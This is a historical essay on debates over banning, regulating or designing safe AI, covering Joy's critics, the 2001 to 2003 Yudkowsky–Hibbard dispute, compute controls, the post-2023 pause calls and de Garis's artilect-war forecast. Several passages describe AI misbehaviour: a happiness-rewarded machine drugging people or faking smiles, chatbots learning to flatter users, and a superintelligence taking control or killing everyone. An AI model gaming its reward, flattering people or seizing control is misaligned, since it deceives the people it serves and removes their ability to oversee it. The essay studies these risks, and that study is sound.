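These are good reasons to fear a ban, but the alternatives would also need enforcement. Kurzweil wanted more surveillance, and he noted that intelligence agencies already scanned telephone calls for particular words. If anyone with a computer could design a plague, a government that allowed the research would have to watch as many people as one that banned it, and might have to watch them more closely, because a legal laboratory could hide an illegal project. More did not compare how much surveillance the two policies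 would need.

The amount of coercion needed also depends on the technology. International inspectors have checked nuclear plants for decades without turning any country into a dictatorship, because there are few plants and they are hard to hide. Reynolds was right that the nanotechnology of 2003 had no such sites to inspect, but the largest AI projects of 2026 need enormous data centres, which inspectors could check in a similar way.

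### Judging a technology in advance

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that people could choose which technologies to give up. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he gave two examples from his own field. In 1963 engineers built computers that many people could use at once, to share the cost of a $2 million processor. In 1970 the US Defense Department's research agency pioneered the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying its contractors more computers. Both projects succeeded because they let people share information, which their builders had not intended. Dertouzos added that Joy expected people to judge technologies that did not exist, when they still could not say whether cars or nuclear power had done more good than harm.

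His examples show that people are bad at predicting what a technology will be used for, but banning one specific danger requires much less foresight. Kurzweil and Dertouzos argued about this in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* in January 2001. Kurzweil said that nobody has to anticipate every use of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can make self-copying pathogens. Being unable to foresee a technology's effects is also no argument for going ahead with it, because those effects could be harmful.

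Dertouzos replied that a technology is like an axe, which can be used to build a house or kill an enemy. He argued that the ratio of good people to evil ones stays roughly constant, so the ratio of good uses to evil uses does too. Even if that is true, it is little comfort when each evil use can do more damage. Suppose one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could. A world of six billion people would contain 600 such people. The police could handle them if they only had axes, but any one of them with a sufficiently deadly pathogen might be able to kill everyone.

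Dertouzos also thought that the intelligent machines Joy described might never arrive. He wrote that faster chips would not make computers smarter, any more than moving their arms faster makes people smarter. Kurzweil answered that he had recently talked with a German speaker through a program that translated their speech as they spoke. Dertouzos did not count this as intelligence, but he said that nobody knew whether machine intelligence would come. He wanted people to wait for evidence that the dangers were not imaginary, and to be ready to stop when danger was imminent. This is sensible if the evidence comes early enough and people can still stop, but Joy doubted both.

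Brown and Duguid thought that Joy, like many forecasters, had looked at the technologies and left out the society around them. In 1940 a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Costs, protests and regulation had slowed nuclear power, which counted against Joy's claim that the world was moving into the new century with no brakes. More recently, genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian protesters and shoppers resisted them. By 2001 one supporter was calling food biotechnology dead.

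The supporter's judgment was premature. Farmers planted modified crops on about 50 million hectares in 2001 and about 190 million in 2019, though on very little land in the European Union. Society slowed the technology where the public wanted it slowed, but it spread elsewhere. The example also supports Joy more than Brown and Duguid allowed. Society slowed these crops because some people raised an alarm and demanded that others stop, as Joy was trying to do.

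Their reassurance about robots has held up less well. They reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. They also thought machines would pose little threat to society until they could do things like take a class, reach an agreement or get through a committee meeting. AI systems can now follow lessons, negotiate and work in teams, so this argument no longer offers much reassurance.

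### The people whom research might save

Kurzweil and More also argued that relinquishment would lead to deaths. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that scientists were abandoning all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the methods. More wrote that humans were already going extinct one by one, through ageing and death, and that it would be unforgivable to hold back the research that might save them. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little and might bring an infinite reward. He thought Joy had similarly understated the harm relinquishment would do and overstated its chance of success.

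That is a fair criticism, because Joy said little about the patients who would lose treatments. But More went further and said he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress more than mere survival. A person may reasonably risk their own life for those goals, but More's choice would also risk everyone else's.

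The environmentalist Bill McKibben took the other side in *Enough* (2003). He wrote mainly about genetic engineering, but he also wanted research on human-level AI to stop. He argued that people in rich countries already had enough technology to live well, and that further engineering would remove the limits and efforts that give life meaning. For example, he thought an athlete whose parents had chosen her genes for endurance could never be sure that a victory was her own. He also compared technology to beer, saying that one or two are good but anyone who drinks eight will almost certainly regret it.

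Kurzweil replied that the comparison left out how much suffering remained. This is a strong answer to anyone who would end medical progress, but McKibben drew a finer distinction than Kurzweil acknowledged, at least on genetics. He accepted gene therapy for sick patients but objected to changing the genes that children inherit.

In its 2003 report *The Big Down*, the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, asked governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials while they studied the effects on health, the environment and society. Hughes describes its demand as a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, which is much broader. A ban on sales avoids most of the problems that Reynolds raised, because it is much harder to hide the sale of a product such as sunscreen than to hide research. Governments did not adopt the moratorium, though the European Union has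 required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials since 2013. A ban on sales would give less protection against AI, because a company or an army can use a dangerous system without selling it.

### Hughes's alternative

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy that the threats were real and might be apocalyptic, but he agreed with Joy's critics that bans would not work. He had argued in 2001 that a country that outlaws a technology only moves the research to other countries. That objection is strong when other countries want the research, as they do with AI, but weaker when they don't. For example, after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

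In his 2007 chapter, Hughes gave three further reasons to reject relinquishment. Governments will not give up technologies that also cure diseases and produce energy. They also need the research for defence, because scientists cannot develop vaccines against smallpox or Ebola without working with the viruses. Finally, nature is dangerous too, and new technologies might protect people from epidemics, climate change or asteroids, so over several decades renouncing them could be riskier than continuing.

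He wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories and enforce the rules, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Monitoring would have to be even more invasive than nuclear inspection, because a dangerous biology laboratory can be very small. He adopted the biologist George Church's proposal that DNA-making machines should block the production of dangerous pathogens, and that manufacturers should sell the machines only to approved laboratories. For AI, he thought that inspecting facilities was irrelevant and that monitoring would have to cover the world's computer networks. The groups that fight computer viruses could also watch for signs of machines developing a will of their own. A special tax on companies would fund safety research.

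Hughes acknowledged obstacles to the agencies he proposed. The United States and Russia had refused to accept anytime, anywhere inspections of their nuclear facilities, and the United Nations had no force of its own to make countries obey. He admitted that his agencies might sound as unrealistic as a complete ban.

The main weakness of Hughes's case for regulation is that countries too protective of their secrets to accept a ban may also be too protective to accept his inspectors. Regulation has one advantage, because a country can sign up and still keep most of the technology's benefits, so it has less reason to refuse or cheat. That advantage shrinks as the rules get stricter. Hughes also wrongly thought that facilities would not matter for AI, which made his proposal look harder to carry out than it now is.

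### Technologies that people have given up

McKibben disagreed with those who thought that nobody could stop technology, because some societies had already turned one down. He cited China's retreat from seafaring, Japan's from firearms, and Western decisions to abandon DDT, CFCs and genetically modified crops.

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions, some of which reached East Africa. The imperial court then ended them, which was easy because it had paid for the voyages itself, they cost a lot and earned little, and no rival fleet threatened China. Private overseas trade was profitable, and when the court banned it, smugglers continued it until officials relaxed the ban in 1567. AI is far more like this private trade than like Zheng He's expeditions, so the precedent is better evidence for Kurzweil than for McKibben.

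Japanese smiths learned to make guns from the Portuguese in the 1540s, and by the end of the century Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended the civil wars, they restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops and production fell, though farmers kept guns to drive off animals. The policy lasted for more than two centuries because one government controlled the country, admitted few foreigners and had no major war to fight. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan could not resist them, and it soon rearmed. A government that restricted AI today would face well-equipped rivals from the start.

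DDT and CFCs were easier to give up because people had substitutes. The United States banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972, when farmers could buy others, and an international treaty still allows countries to use it against malaria. CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually joined. A few companies made most of the gases and could profit from replacements, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Cheating could also be detected. When emissions of one CFC rose in the 2010s, scientists measured the air and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

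The protocol is good evidence that a worldwide ban can work. But general machine intelligence has no substitute, and a secret AI project would not release a gas that others could detect.

Joy's own precedent, biological weapons, is closer to AI because peaceful and forbidden work look alike and cheating is easy to hide. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it in apparently civilian institutes. According to Hughes, its scientists explored combinations of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001 but stayed in the convention, although Hughes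 writes that it withdrew.

Max More could have cited the Soviet programme as proof that unilateral relinquishment is unilateral disarmament. But the United States came to little harm by giving up its biological weapons, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and because generals found germs slow and hard to control. A country that gave up AI might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

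The countries that complied with the convention gave up weapons but continued biological research, including work on vaccines. The convention is therefore a precedent for Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment more than for abandoning a field. People can at least say what it forbids, even if inspectors would struggle to check compliance. The line is much harder to draw for AI, because the ability to plan, write programs or persuade people is useful for both good and bad purposes.

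### Calls for pauses and bans since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A short delay by a handful of companies was far less than Joy had wanted, but the leading companies did not pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company that July.

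The institute organised a shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers. In Kurzweil's terms, this is nearer to fine-grained relinquishment than to giving up a field, because work on less powerful AI could continue. The prohibition would be difficult to apply because companies move towards superintelligence by improving the systems they already sell, and there is no agreed test for when the next improvement would go too far.

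Neither document could force anyone to stop. A court or a government could, but only within its own country, so an American ban would leave Chinese companies free to continue. Hughes had raised much the same problem in 2001.

A company could also impose a partial ban on itself, without a treaty or an inspector, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of a model's training. But a model that is good at programming could probably work out a lot of hacking without that material. Kaczynski's claim that people cannot keep the good parts of technology without the bad may therefore apply, at least partly, within a single model.

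If the company let anyone download the finished model, a user with enough computing power could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

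## Regulation or better design: the dispute of 2001 to 2003

Joy's critics mostly hoped that inspectors, defensive technology or the market would contain dangerous inventions. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought none of these would contain a machine far more intelligent than people, so safety had to come from its goals. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, to build such a machine. In 2001 he published a design for Friendly AI, his term for AI whose goals benefit humans and continue to do so as it improves itself. In a chapter on policy, he opposed both regulation and bans.

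Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also wanted machines with good values, but he thought powerful organisations would build such machines only if a government forced them to. The two men argued about this on internet mailing lists in May 2003.

### Why Yudkowsky opposed delay

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed that people can choose between risks but cannot avoid them all. He therefore asked which technologies should be developed first.

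He argued that AI is the only powerful technology that can have a conscience. A Friendly AI working in nanotechnology could help to build defences and refuse to build weapons, while safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe. He concluded that it was best to tackle Friendly AI first. This argument is good only if designers are likely to succeed in making AI Friendly, because otherwise hurrying AI ahead of nanotechnology just brings the larger danger forward.

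Yudkowsky's argument about computing power was more original. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and the figure doubled every couple of years. He argued that researchers with more computing power need less understanding to build an AI, but that extra power does not make it easier to give the AI good goals, because that depends on understanding. As computers improved, more people would therefore be able to build an AI without being able to make it Friendly. Eventually a lone hacker might build one, or somebody might create one by accident. He thought the best time to build Friendly AI was shortly after computers became powerful enough for any AI at all.

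His premise has held up well. Developers now train AI systems with enormous amounts of computing power and only partly understand how they work. But the premise is mainly a reason not to delay safety research. If a ban held back the people who wanted to build AI while theorists kept working on safe goals, the theorists would gain time. Yudkowsky answered that a ban would not stop everyone, and that it would also keep ideas about Friendly AI from spreading among researchers.

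He also thought that making an AI Friendly might require deep understanding but would take less than a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI, so a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. The exception was a world with so much computing power that researchers could evolve an AI instead of designing it. Safety would then take most of the effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in such a world, but not a hundred. Modern training, in which a computer automatically adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, looks more like this exception than like the hand-built design he had in mind.

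### Two minus signs and a plus

Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment in his section headings, and a plus sign beside what he called selective support.

He opposed regulation partly because of who would write the rules. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI. He thought a committee or Congress would enforce whatever sounded most plausible to its members. Every proposal he had heard was for some "unbreakable" restraint, such as Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought this was hopeless, because once an AI no longer wants to be Friendly, people have already lost.

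Yudkowsky also thought officials could not check compliance. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can verify the encryption fairly easily, but can't verify that programmers have been honest with themselves about why they gave an AI a particular goal. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write well-organised code, because those who don't understand the idea will produce code that only looks organised.

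This is a strong objection to any law that is supposed to guarantee a Friendly AI, but most safety rules don't guarantee safety. A crash test is worthwhile if it keeps the worst cars off the road. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that a review board could help if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but he thought the harm to all the other projects would probably be greater.

Yudkowsky's later views support his warning against writing a theory into law. In June 2006 he wrote that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and that it was a legitimate example of what not to do. If Congress had required his design in 2001, it would have enforced a mistake. But the episode also counts against leaving safety to the brightest researchers, since one of them would have built the same flawed design voluntarily.

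On relinquishment, he objected to Joy's repeated use of "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could more easily end world hunger. He distinguished AI from technologies such as cloning, which a society can keep rare. A ban on AI would have to stop everyone from building it even once, while improving computers brought it within reach of more and more people. He wanted to see the whole world give up nuclear weapons as a test case before he believed that anyone could halt the growth of computing.

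Like Kurzweil and More, he thought a failed ban would leave the work to less responsible people. He had raised this worry in a 1999 mailing-list post, *Principle of Nonsuppression*, fearing that Iraq might get nanotechnology instead of the United States. He admitted then that he was "still running the numbers".

On 30 April 2001 Yudkowsky gave a numerical example to a list member who agreed with Joy and wanted people to hold back until they were ready. He compared a fixed 20% risk of catastrophe with a gamble that offered a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk. The gamble is much worse, with an overall risk of 59.4%. He thought Joy would still choose the gamble, because Joy treated every risk to humanity's existence as equally unacceptable.

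Yudkowsky's example was unfair to Joy, who thought relinquishment difficult but never put its chance of success at 1%. With the same two risks, relinquishment is the better choice if it has more than a two-thirds chance of working. A chance that high would have been hard to defend in 2001, but the example illustrates Yudkowsky's opinion of relinquishment without giving evidence for it.

Selective support means choosing the technology you like and trying to speed it up. It is attractive because it works without a majority. Each new supporter helps a little, whereas a ban does nothing until its supporters have enough political power. In 2008 Yudkowsky classified strategies by how many people had to cooperate.

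Supporters of safe AI may also speed up other AI, since they cannot choose who acts on their message. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an essay from 2025, argues that the institute's plan predictably inspired others, including the companies DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. It mentions that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. One reader replied that the plan itself probably did little to speed up the race, though Yudkowsky's publicity for the importance of AI may have done so.

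### Machines that love people

In a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) agreed with Yudkowsky on two important points. He thought people would never accept Joy's ban, because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting. He also rejected Asimov's laws, because he expected a superintelligent machine to look for loopholes like a brilliant lawyer.

Hibbard wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would train a simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what it had learned into a more powerful machine as its basic values, so that human happiness rewarded it and unhappiness punished it. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever has brought it reward. Hibbard saw that a machine told to maximise average happiness might let unhappy people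 die, so he took a mother's love for each of her children as his model. He also thought the machine should have no values that served its own interests.

He expected the public to support a law requiring such machines, much as people support safety rules for cars and household chemicals. The comparison understates the political difficulty. Dangerous cars injure people visibly and regulators can learn from the accidents, but they might not get a second chance after a superintelligence with bad values is built.

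### Conflict of interest or accident

On 9 May 2003, Hibbard (2003) criticised Yudkowsky for leaving out politics in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. He argued that individual researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would soon hear of them and buy or seize them. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, while researchers had $5,000 ones. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. He believed that only a strong public movement, working through elected government and an agency that monitored AI development, could force these organisations to protect everyone else.

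Hibbard also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them. An organisation could follow the guidelines and still interpret the words to suit itself.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it a set that was fair to humanity. Without that knowledge, they would get a machine that did something they hadn't intended. He concluded that people who fought over an AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He admitted that his theory was incomplete, and said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the subject well enough to have written them.

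Hibbard was right about who would own the most powerful systems, since a few large companies now train them in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky had a good point about accidents, but he was wrong to treat them as an alternative to conflicts of interest. A company that expects to profit by finishing first has a reason to test less, so a conflict of interest can cause an accident.

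Yudkowsky's confidence in the researchers is also hard to justify. He found it hard to believe that anyone capable of creating a Friendly AI would use the skill for something "small and mean", but ability does not guarantee good motives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), formerly the Singularity Institute, writes that its founders first assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption about machines but still relied on a version of it for the people who would build them.

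He listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, including that AI would improve gradually, that giving it values was easy, and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. Hibbard denied saying that any of this was simple, and pointed out that government workers already regulated nuclear power. That precedent supports him only partly, because nuclear inspectors work with well-understood physics and can measure radiation, while an AI inspector in 2003 had no agreed theory of what made a design safe.

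The dispute depended heavily on how fast AI would progress. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, thought regulation and careful review made sense if AI arrived gradually, but not if one project suddenly leapt ahead. Yudkowsky worried about such a leap, and said he might let ordinary politics handle AIs that could not rapidly improve themselves. Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, long enough for voters to become alarmed and politicians to act. Events have so far favoured Hibbard on this point, because legislatures took up AI well before anyone had built a superintelligence.

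### One enforceable rule

On 26 May Hibbard set out three choices for governments:

- **Prohibit AI**, as Joy wanted. Hibbard thought this technically impossible and politically unlikely.
- **Allow it without regulation**, as the institute wanted. He thought the public would never accept this, and that it would almost certainly lead to unsafe AI.
- **Allow it and regulate it.** He called this the best of a set of bad alternatives.

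He did not want regulation immediately, because nothing then approached real intelligence and rules would only get in the way of experiments.

To the objection that rules would slow honest projects and let outlaws win, he replied that an outlaw would have to hide its computers and experts, while the government could pay for a safe project on the scale of the atomic bomb programme. He was less sure what to do about countries that refused to regulate, but he hoped that non-democracies would gradually disappear and that the richer democracies would finish first. That hope looks weaker today, since China is now the main rival of the United States in AI.

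The same day, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if the government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard answered on 29 May with a draft regulation. It required any machine that learns and can perform at least 10^15 operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial value. A machine counted as learning if its responses changed over time, so most weather models would be exempt, and other harmless programs could apply for exemptions. The threshold was about 25 times the speed of the large computing centre he cited as an example of where AI would probably first appear.

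He proposed two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Under the milder one, private projects could get licences, but inspectors would join their design teams and the designers would have to prove that their work complied.

To catch outlaws, he would start with the chip factories, because there are few of them. Powerful chips would detect when they were part of a large cluster working on a single problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Another option was to sell chips above 10^11 or 10^12 operations per second only to certified computing centres. The police would recruit informers, since many people would know about any ambitious project. Treaties would create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

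Hibbard also listed events that could defeat the plan. A new technology might make enormous computing power cheap, somebody might build a human-level AI on a modest machine, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStations.

His numbers became outdated. Graphics chips for home computers passed 10^12 operations per second in 2008, and by 2022 a single AI chip could perform about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, the kind used in training. A fixed limit would have needed frequent revision. But his method was sensible, and later proposals to limit computing also relied on large clusters and chip factories being hard to hide.

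Yudkowsky attacked the value that the rule required. He argued that a machine rewarded by signs of happiness could drug people, or make vast numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy faces. It would appear to work well until it was powerful enough to do such things. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would learn that lasting happiness comes from things like family, freedom and useful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

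The reply fails because Hibbard cares about his wife and values the sound for what it tells him about her. A machine that cares only about the sound might understand what makes people happy and still choose the tape recording. AI companies have since met a mild form of this problem. They train chatbots partly on a learned measure of human approval, and some chatbots have learned to flatter users.

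Yudkowsky therefore showed that Hibbard's rule could have required a dangerous design, but his objection does not apply to the other half of the proposal, the control of large computers. He thought the largest computers were dangerous because people who did not understand AI could use them to build it by brute force, which is a reason to want that control. Hibbard's plan would have needed only to restrict who could combine many powerful chips, not to stop computers from improving.

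Yudkowsky also came close to meeting his own challenge when he remarked that, if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement design, which he considered "invariably fatal". Such a ban would be specific, and by his reasoning it would improve the odds if officials could enforce it. Hibbard answered that prohibiting reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence.

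### Who should decide

A disagreement about democracy underlay the technical argument. Yudkowsky wrote that democracy does not make anyone infallible, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thought this showed contempt for ordinary people and compared it to the attitude of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s.

Yudkowsky was right that a vote cannot make an unsafe design safe. But voters might reasonably want a say in how much risk a private group may impose on them, even if they can't judge its designs. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would it get anyone to use its design without government action?

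*Creating Friendly AI* contains part of an answer. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly superintelligence would probably become a kind of operating system for the Solar System and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. He insisted that the AI would decide this itself, based on what was good for people, and that its programmers would have no special influence. People who doubted that he could build such an AI had little reason to find this reassuring.

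### Whom the rule would slow down

Two risk figures from Yudkowsky's 2001 post can show what was at stake in the argument about regulation. Suppose a careful project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first, and a careless project has a 60% chance. All the other numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Careful project finishes first | Careless project's risk | Total risk |
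|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| The rule slows only the careful project | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| It also makes the careless project safer | 40% | 45% | 35% |
| It slows only the careless project | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Yudkowsky expected the second row, because he thought honest researchers would obey a clumsy law while careless or secretive ones ignored it. Hibbard expected something like the last two rows, because he thought large organisations would have to comply and outlaws would lose time hiding. In the third row, the rule is worthwhile if it brings the careless project's risk below about 53%, even though the careful project still loses time.

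A rule's effect therefore depends on whom it binds. If a few people with ordinary computers could build an AI, Yudkowsky's fear would be well founded. But if building one takes a huge data centre, a government can find careless companies as easily as careful ones, at least within its own borders. Even then, a rule that binds every project can do harm if it requires the wrong design, as Hibbard's might have done.

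### Yudkowsky's turn to a ban

By 2025 Yudkowsky supported the kind of policy he had once called impossible. In his 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. The same year MIRI began to seek an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. It had lost hope that researchers would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected.

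Losing hope in design is enough to reverse the earlier conclusion. Suppose a ban has a 10% chance of working, and a failed ban guarantees that the careless project finishes first. If the careful project has a 20% risk of disaster and the careless one 60%, trying the ban raises the total risk from 40% to 54%. If the risks are instead 95% and 99%, trying the ban lowers the total from 97% to about 89%, because which project finishes first hardly matters when even the careful one would probably end in disaster.

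Yudkowsky also changed his mind about what governments can do. In 2001 he used nuclear weapons as an example of how far humanity was from being able to give up a technology. He and Nate Soares later cited the control of nuclear weapons as a successful precedent for a ban on superintelligence, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. They want the ban enforced by monitoring, and by military force if a country refuses to stop. They argue that no government would break the ban if it understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own leaders.

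They concede that some country might be reckless enough to go ahead if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This is a serious problem for the plan, because many experts think the chance of killing everyone is closer to 5% than to 100%. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%.

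## Hugo de Garis's forecast of a war over godlike machines, 1997 to 2012

Yudkowsky and Hibbard both hoped that people could make AI safe, through good engineering or through law. Hugo de Garis predicted that late in the 21st century, people who wanted to build godlike machines would go to war with people who wanted to stop them, and that billions would die. He built artificial brains for a living and, despite serious misgivings, wanted the godlike machines to exist.

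### A builder of artificial brains

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947, trained in mathematics and physics, and returned to university at 40 for a doctorate in AI. From 1993 to 2000 he worked at ATR, a telecommunications research laboratory near Kyoto. He later worked in Brussels, Utah and China, and retired in 2010.

He evolved small neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells. A computer generated many networks, tested them on a task, kept the best, altered them at random and tested again. He planned to connect thousands of the best networks into a brain. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile by Ben Goertzel, describes the CAM-Brain Machine, a special computer de Garis designed for this work. It did its one job as fast as 10,000 personal computers of the time and cost $400,000.

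De Garis forecast his own project's progress poorly. In a 1997 seminar abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he expected to have a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Bashor (1999) reported in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* that a robot kitten with a 40-million-neuron brain should be running about within a couple of years. In February 2001, the billion neurons were still expected to be about four years away. Starlab, his employer in Brussels, went bankrupt that year. In *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, Broderick (2002) relayed de Garis's statement that the project had died.

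De Garis wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* in 1989 and published it in a philosophy journal in 1990. He called the godlike machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". The article already describes a military conflict on a planetary scale between "Cosmists", who want artilects, and "Terras", who oppose them. The idea reached more people in August 1997, when *Wired* interviewed him. By 1999, according to a passage reproduced in the mailing-list post *Artilects & stuff*, he considered the war "almost inevitable" before 2100. He circulated a draft of his book *The Artilect War* in 2001, published the book in 2005 and summarised it in a conference paper in 2008. He was still discussing the war in June 2012, in Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*.

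In the 2001 draft, de Garis described himself as privately a Cosmist and publicly a Terran, his new name for the opponents. He had refused to choose for about ten years, until friends accused him of hypocrisy. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay from the same year, he wrote that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than never building artilects. But his second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and the thought of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him.

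De Garis kept building artificial brains because he thought they would be useful and harmless for 30 or 40 years, after which humanity could decide whether to continue. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that by then the industry would be the largest in the world and almost impossible to stop. If so, every useful product he helped create would make it harder for humanity to end the work.

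### How much faster than a brain

De Garis used arithmetic to show how powerful an artilect might be. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^4 connections, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits per second, for a total of at most about 10^16 bits per second.

He then assumed that computers would store one bit on each atom by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand has about 10^24 atoms. If each atom can switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the object processes 10^39 bits per second, which he rounded up to 10^40 in the 2008 paper.

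| System | Bits per second | Multiple of one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^16 | 1 |
| Handheld artilect | 10^40 | 10^24 |
| Artilect the size of an asteroid | 10^52 | 10^36 |

The asteroid figure is about right for a rock one kilometre across, if every atom in it computes. In the 2001 essay, de Garis imagined an asteroid hundreds of kilometres across and gave a figure of 10^55.

Heat is a serious difficulty, because an ordinary computer erases information as it works and physics sets a minimum amount of heat for each bit erased. At room temperature, a handheld device erasing 10^40 bits per second would give off more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. De Garis knew that such a machine would explode, and relied on "reversible" computing, which avoids erasing information. Nobody has built a reversible computer remotely like the one he needed. The date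 was also wrong, since ordinary memory chips still use far more than one atom per bit. Researchers at IBM stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory near absolute zero.

De Garis knew that speed alone would not make the machine intelligent. He expected brain science to provide what else was needed, once molecular robots could explore living brains. Japan's K computer reached 10^16 arithmetic operations per second in 2011, but it was no more intelligent than its slower predecessors.

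De Garis's forecast of war does not depend on these enormous numbers, because a machine only somewhat better than people at everything could be frightening enough to provoke one. The numbers matter more to his moral argument. He wrote that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, apparently because it would process that many times as much information. By that measure, a large supercomputer is already worth more than a person, which hardly anyone believes.

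### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

The Cosmists in de Garis's forecast take their name from the cosmos. They think that human beings, who live about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, should not be the last step in evolution. Most have no traditional religion, and building godlike machines gives them one that fits with science. To explain their attitude, de Garis imagined a visitor to Earth three billion years ago who alters all the bacteria so that they can never evolve into larger creatures, which would mean no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. He acknowledged that the rise of larger creatures "was no picnic for the bacteria", but thought that stopping at human beings would be a loss of the same kind.

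The story shows that something valuable can replace something simpler. But bacteria can't want to go on living, and a person can admire Beethoven without agreeing to die so that a successor can make music.

The Terrans, named after the Earth, fear that artilects will come to see humans as pests, and their argument does not depend on this being likely. De Garis compared the artilects' possible attitude to humans with people's attitude to mosquitoes, which they swat without a thought even though a mosquito is a marvel of molecular engineering.

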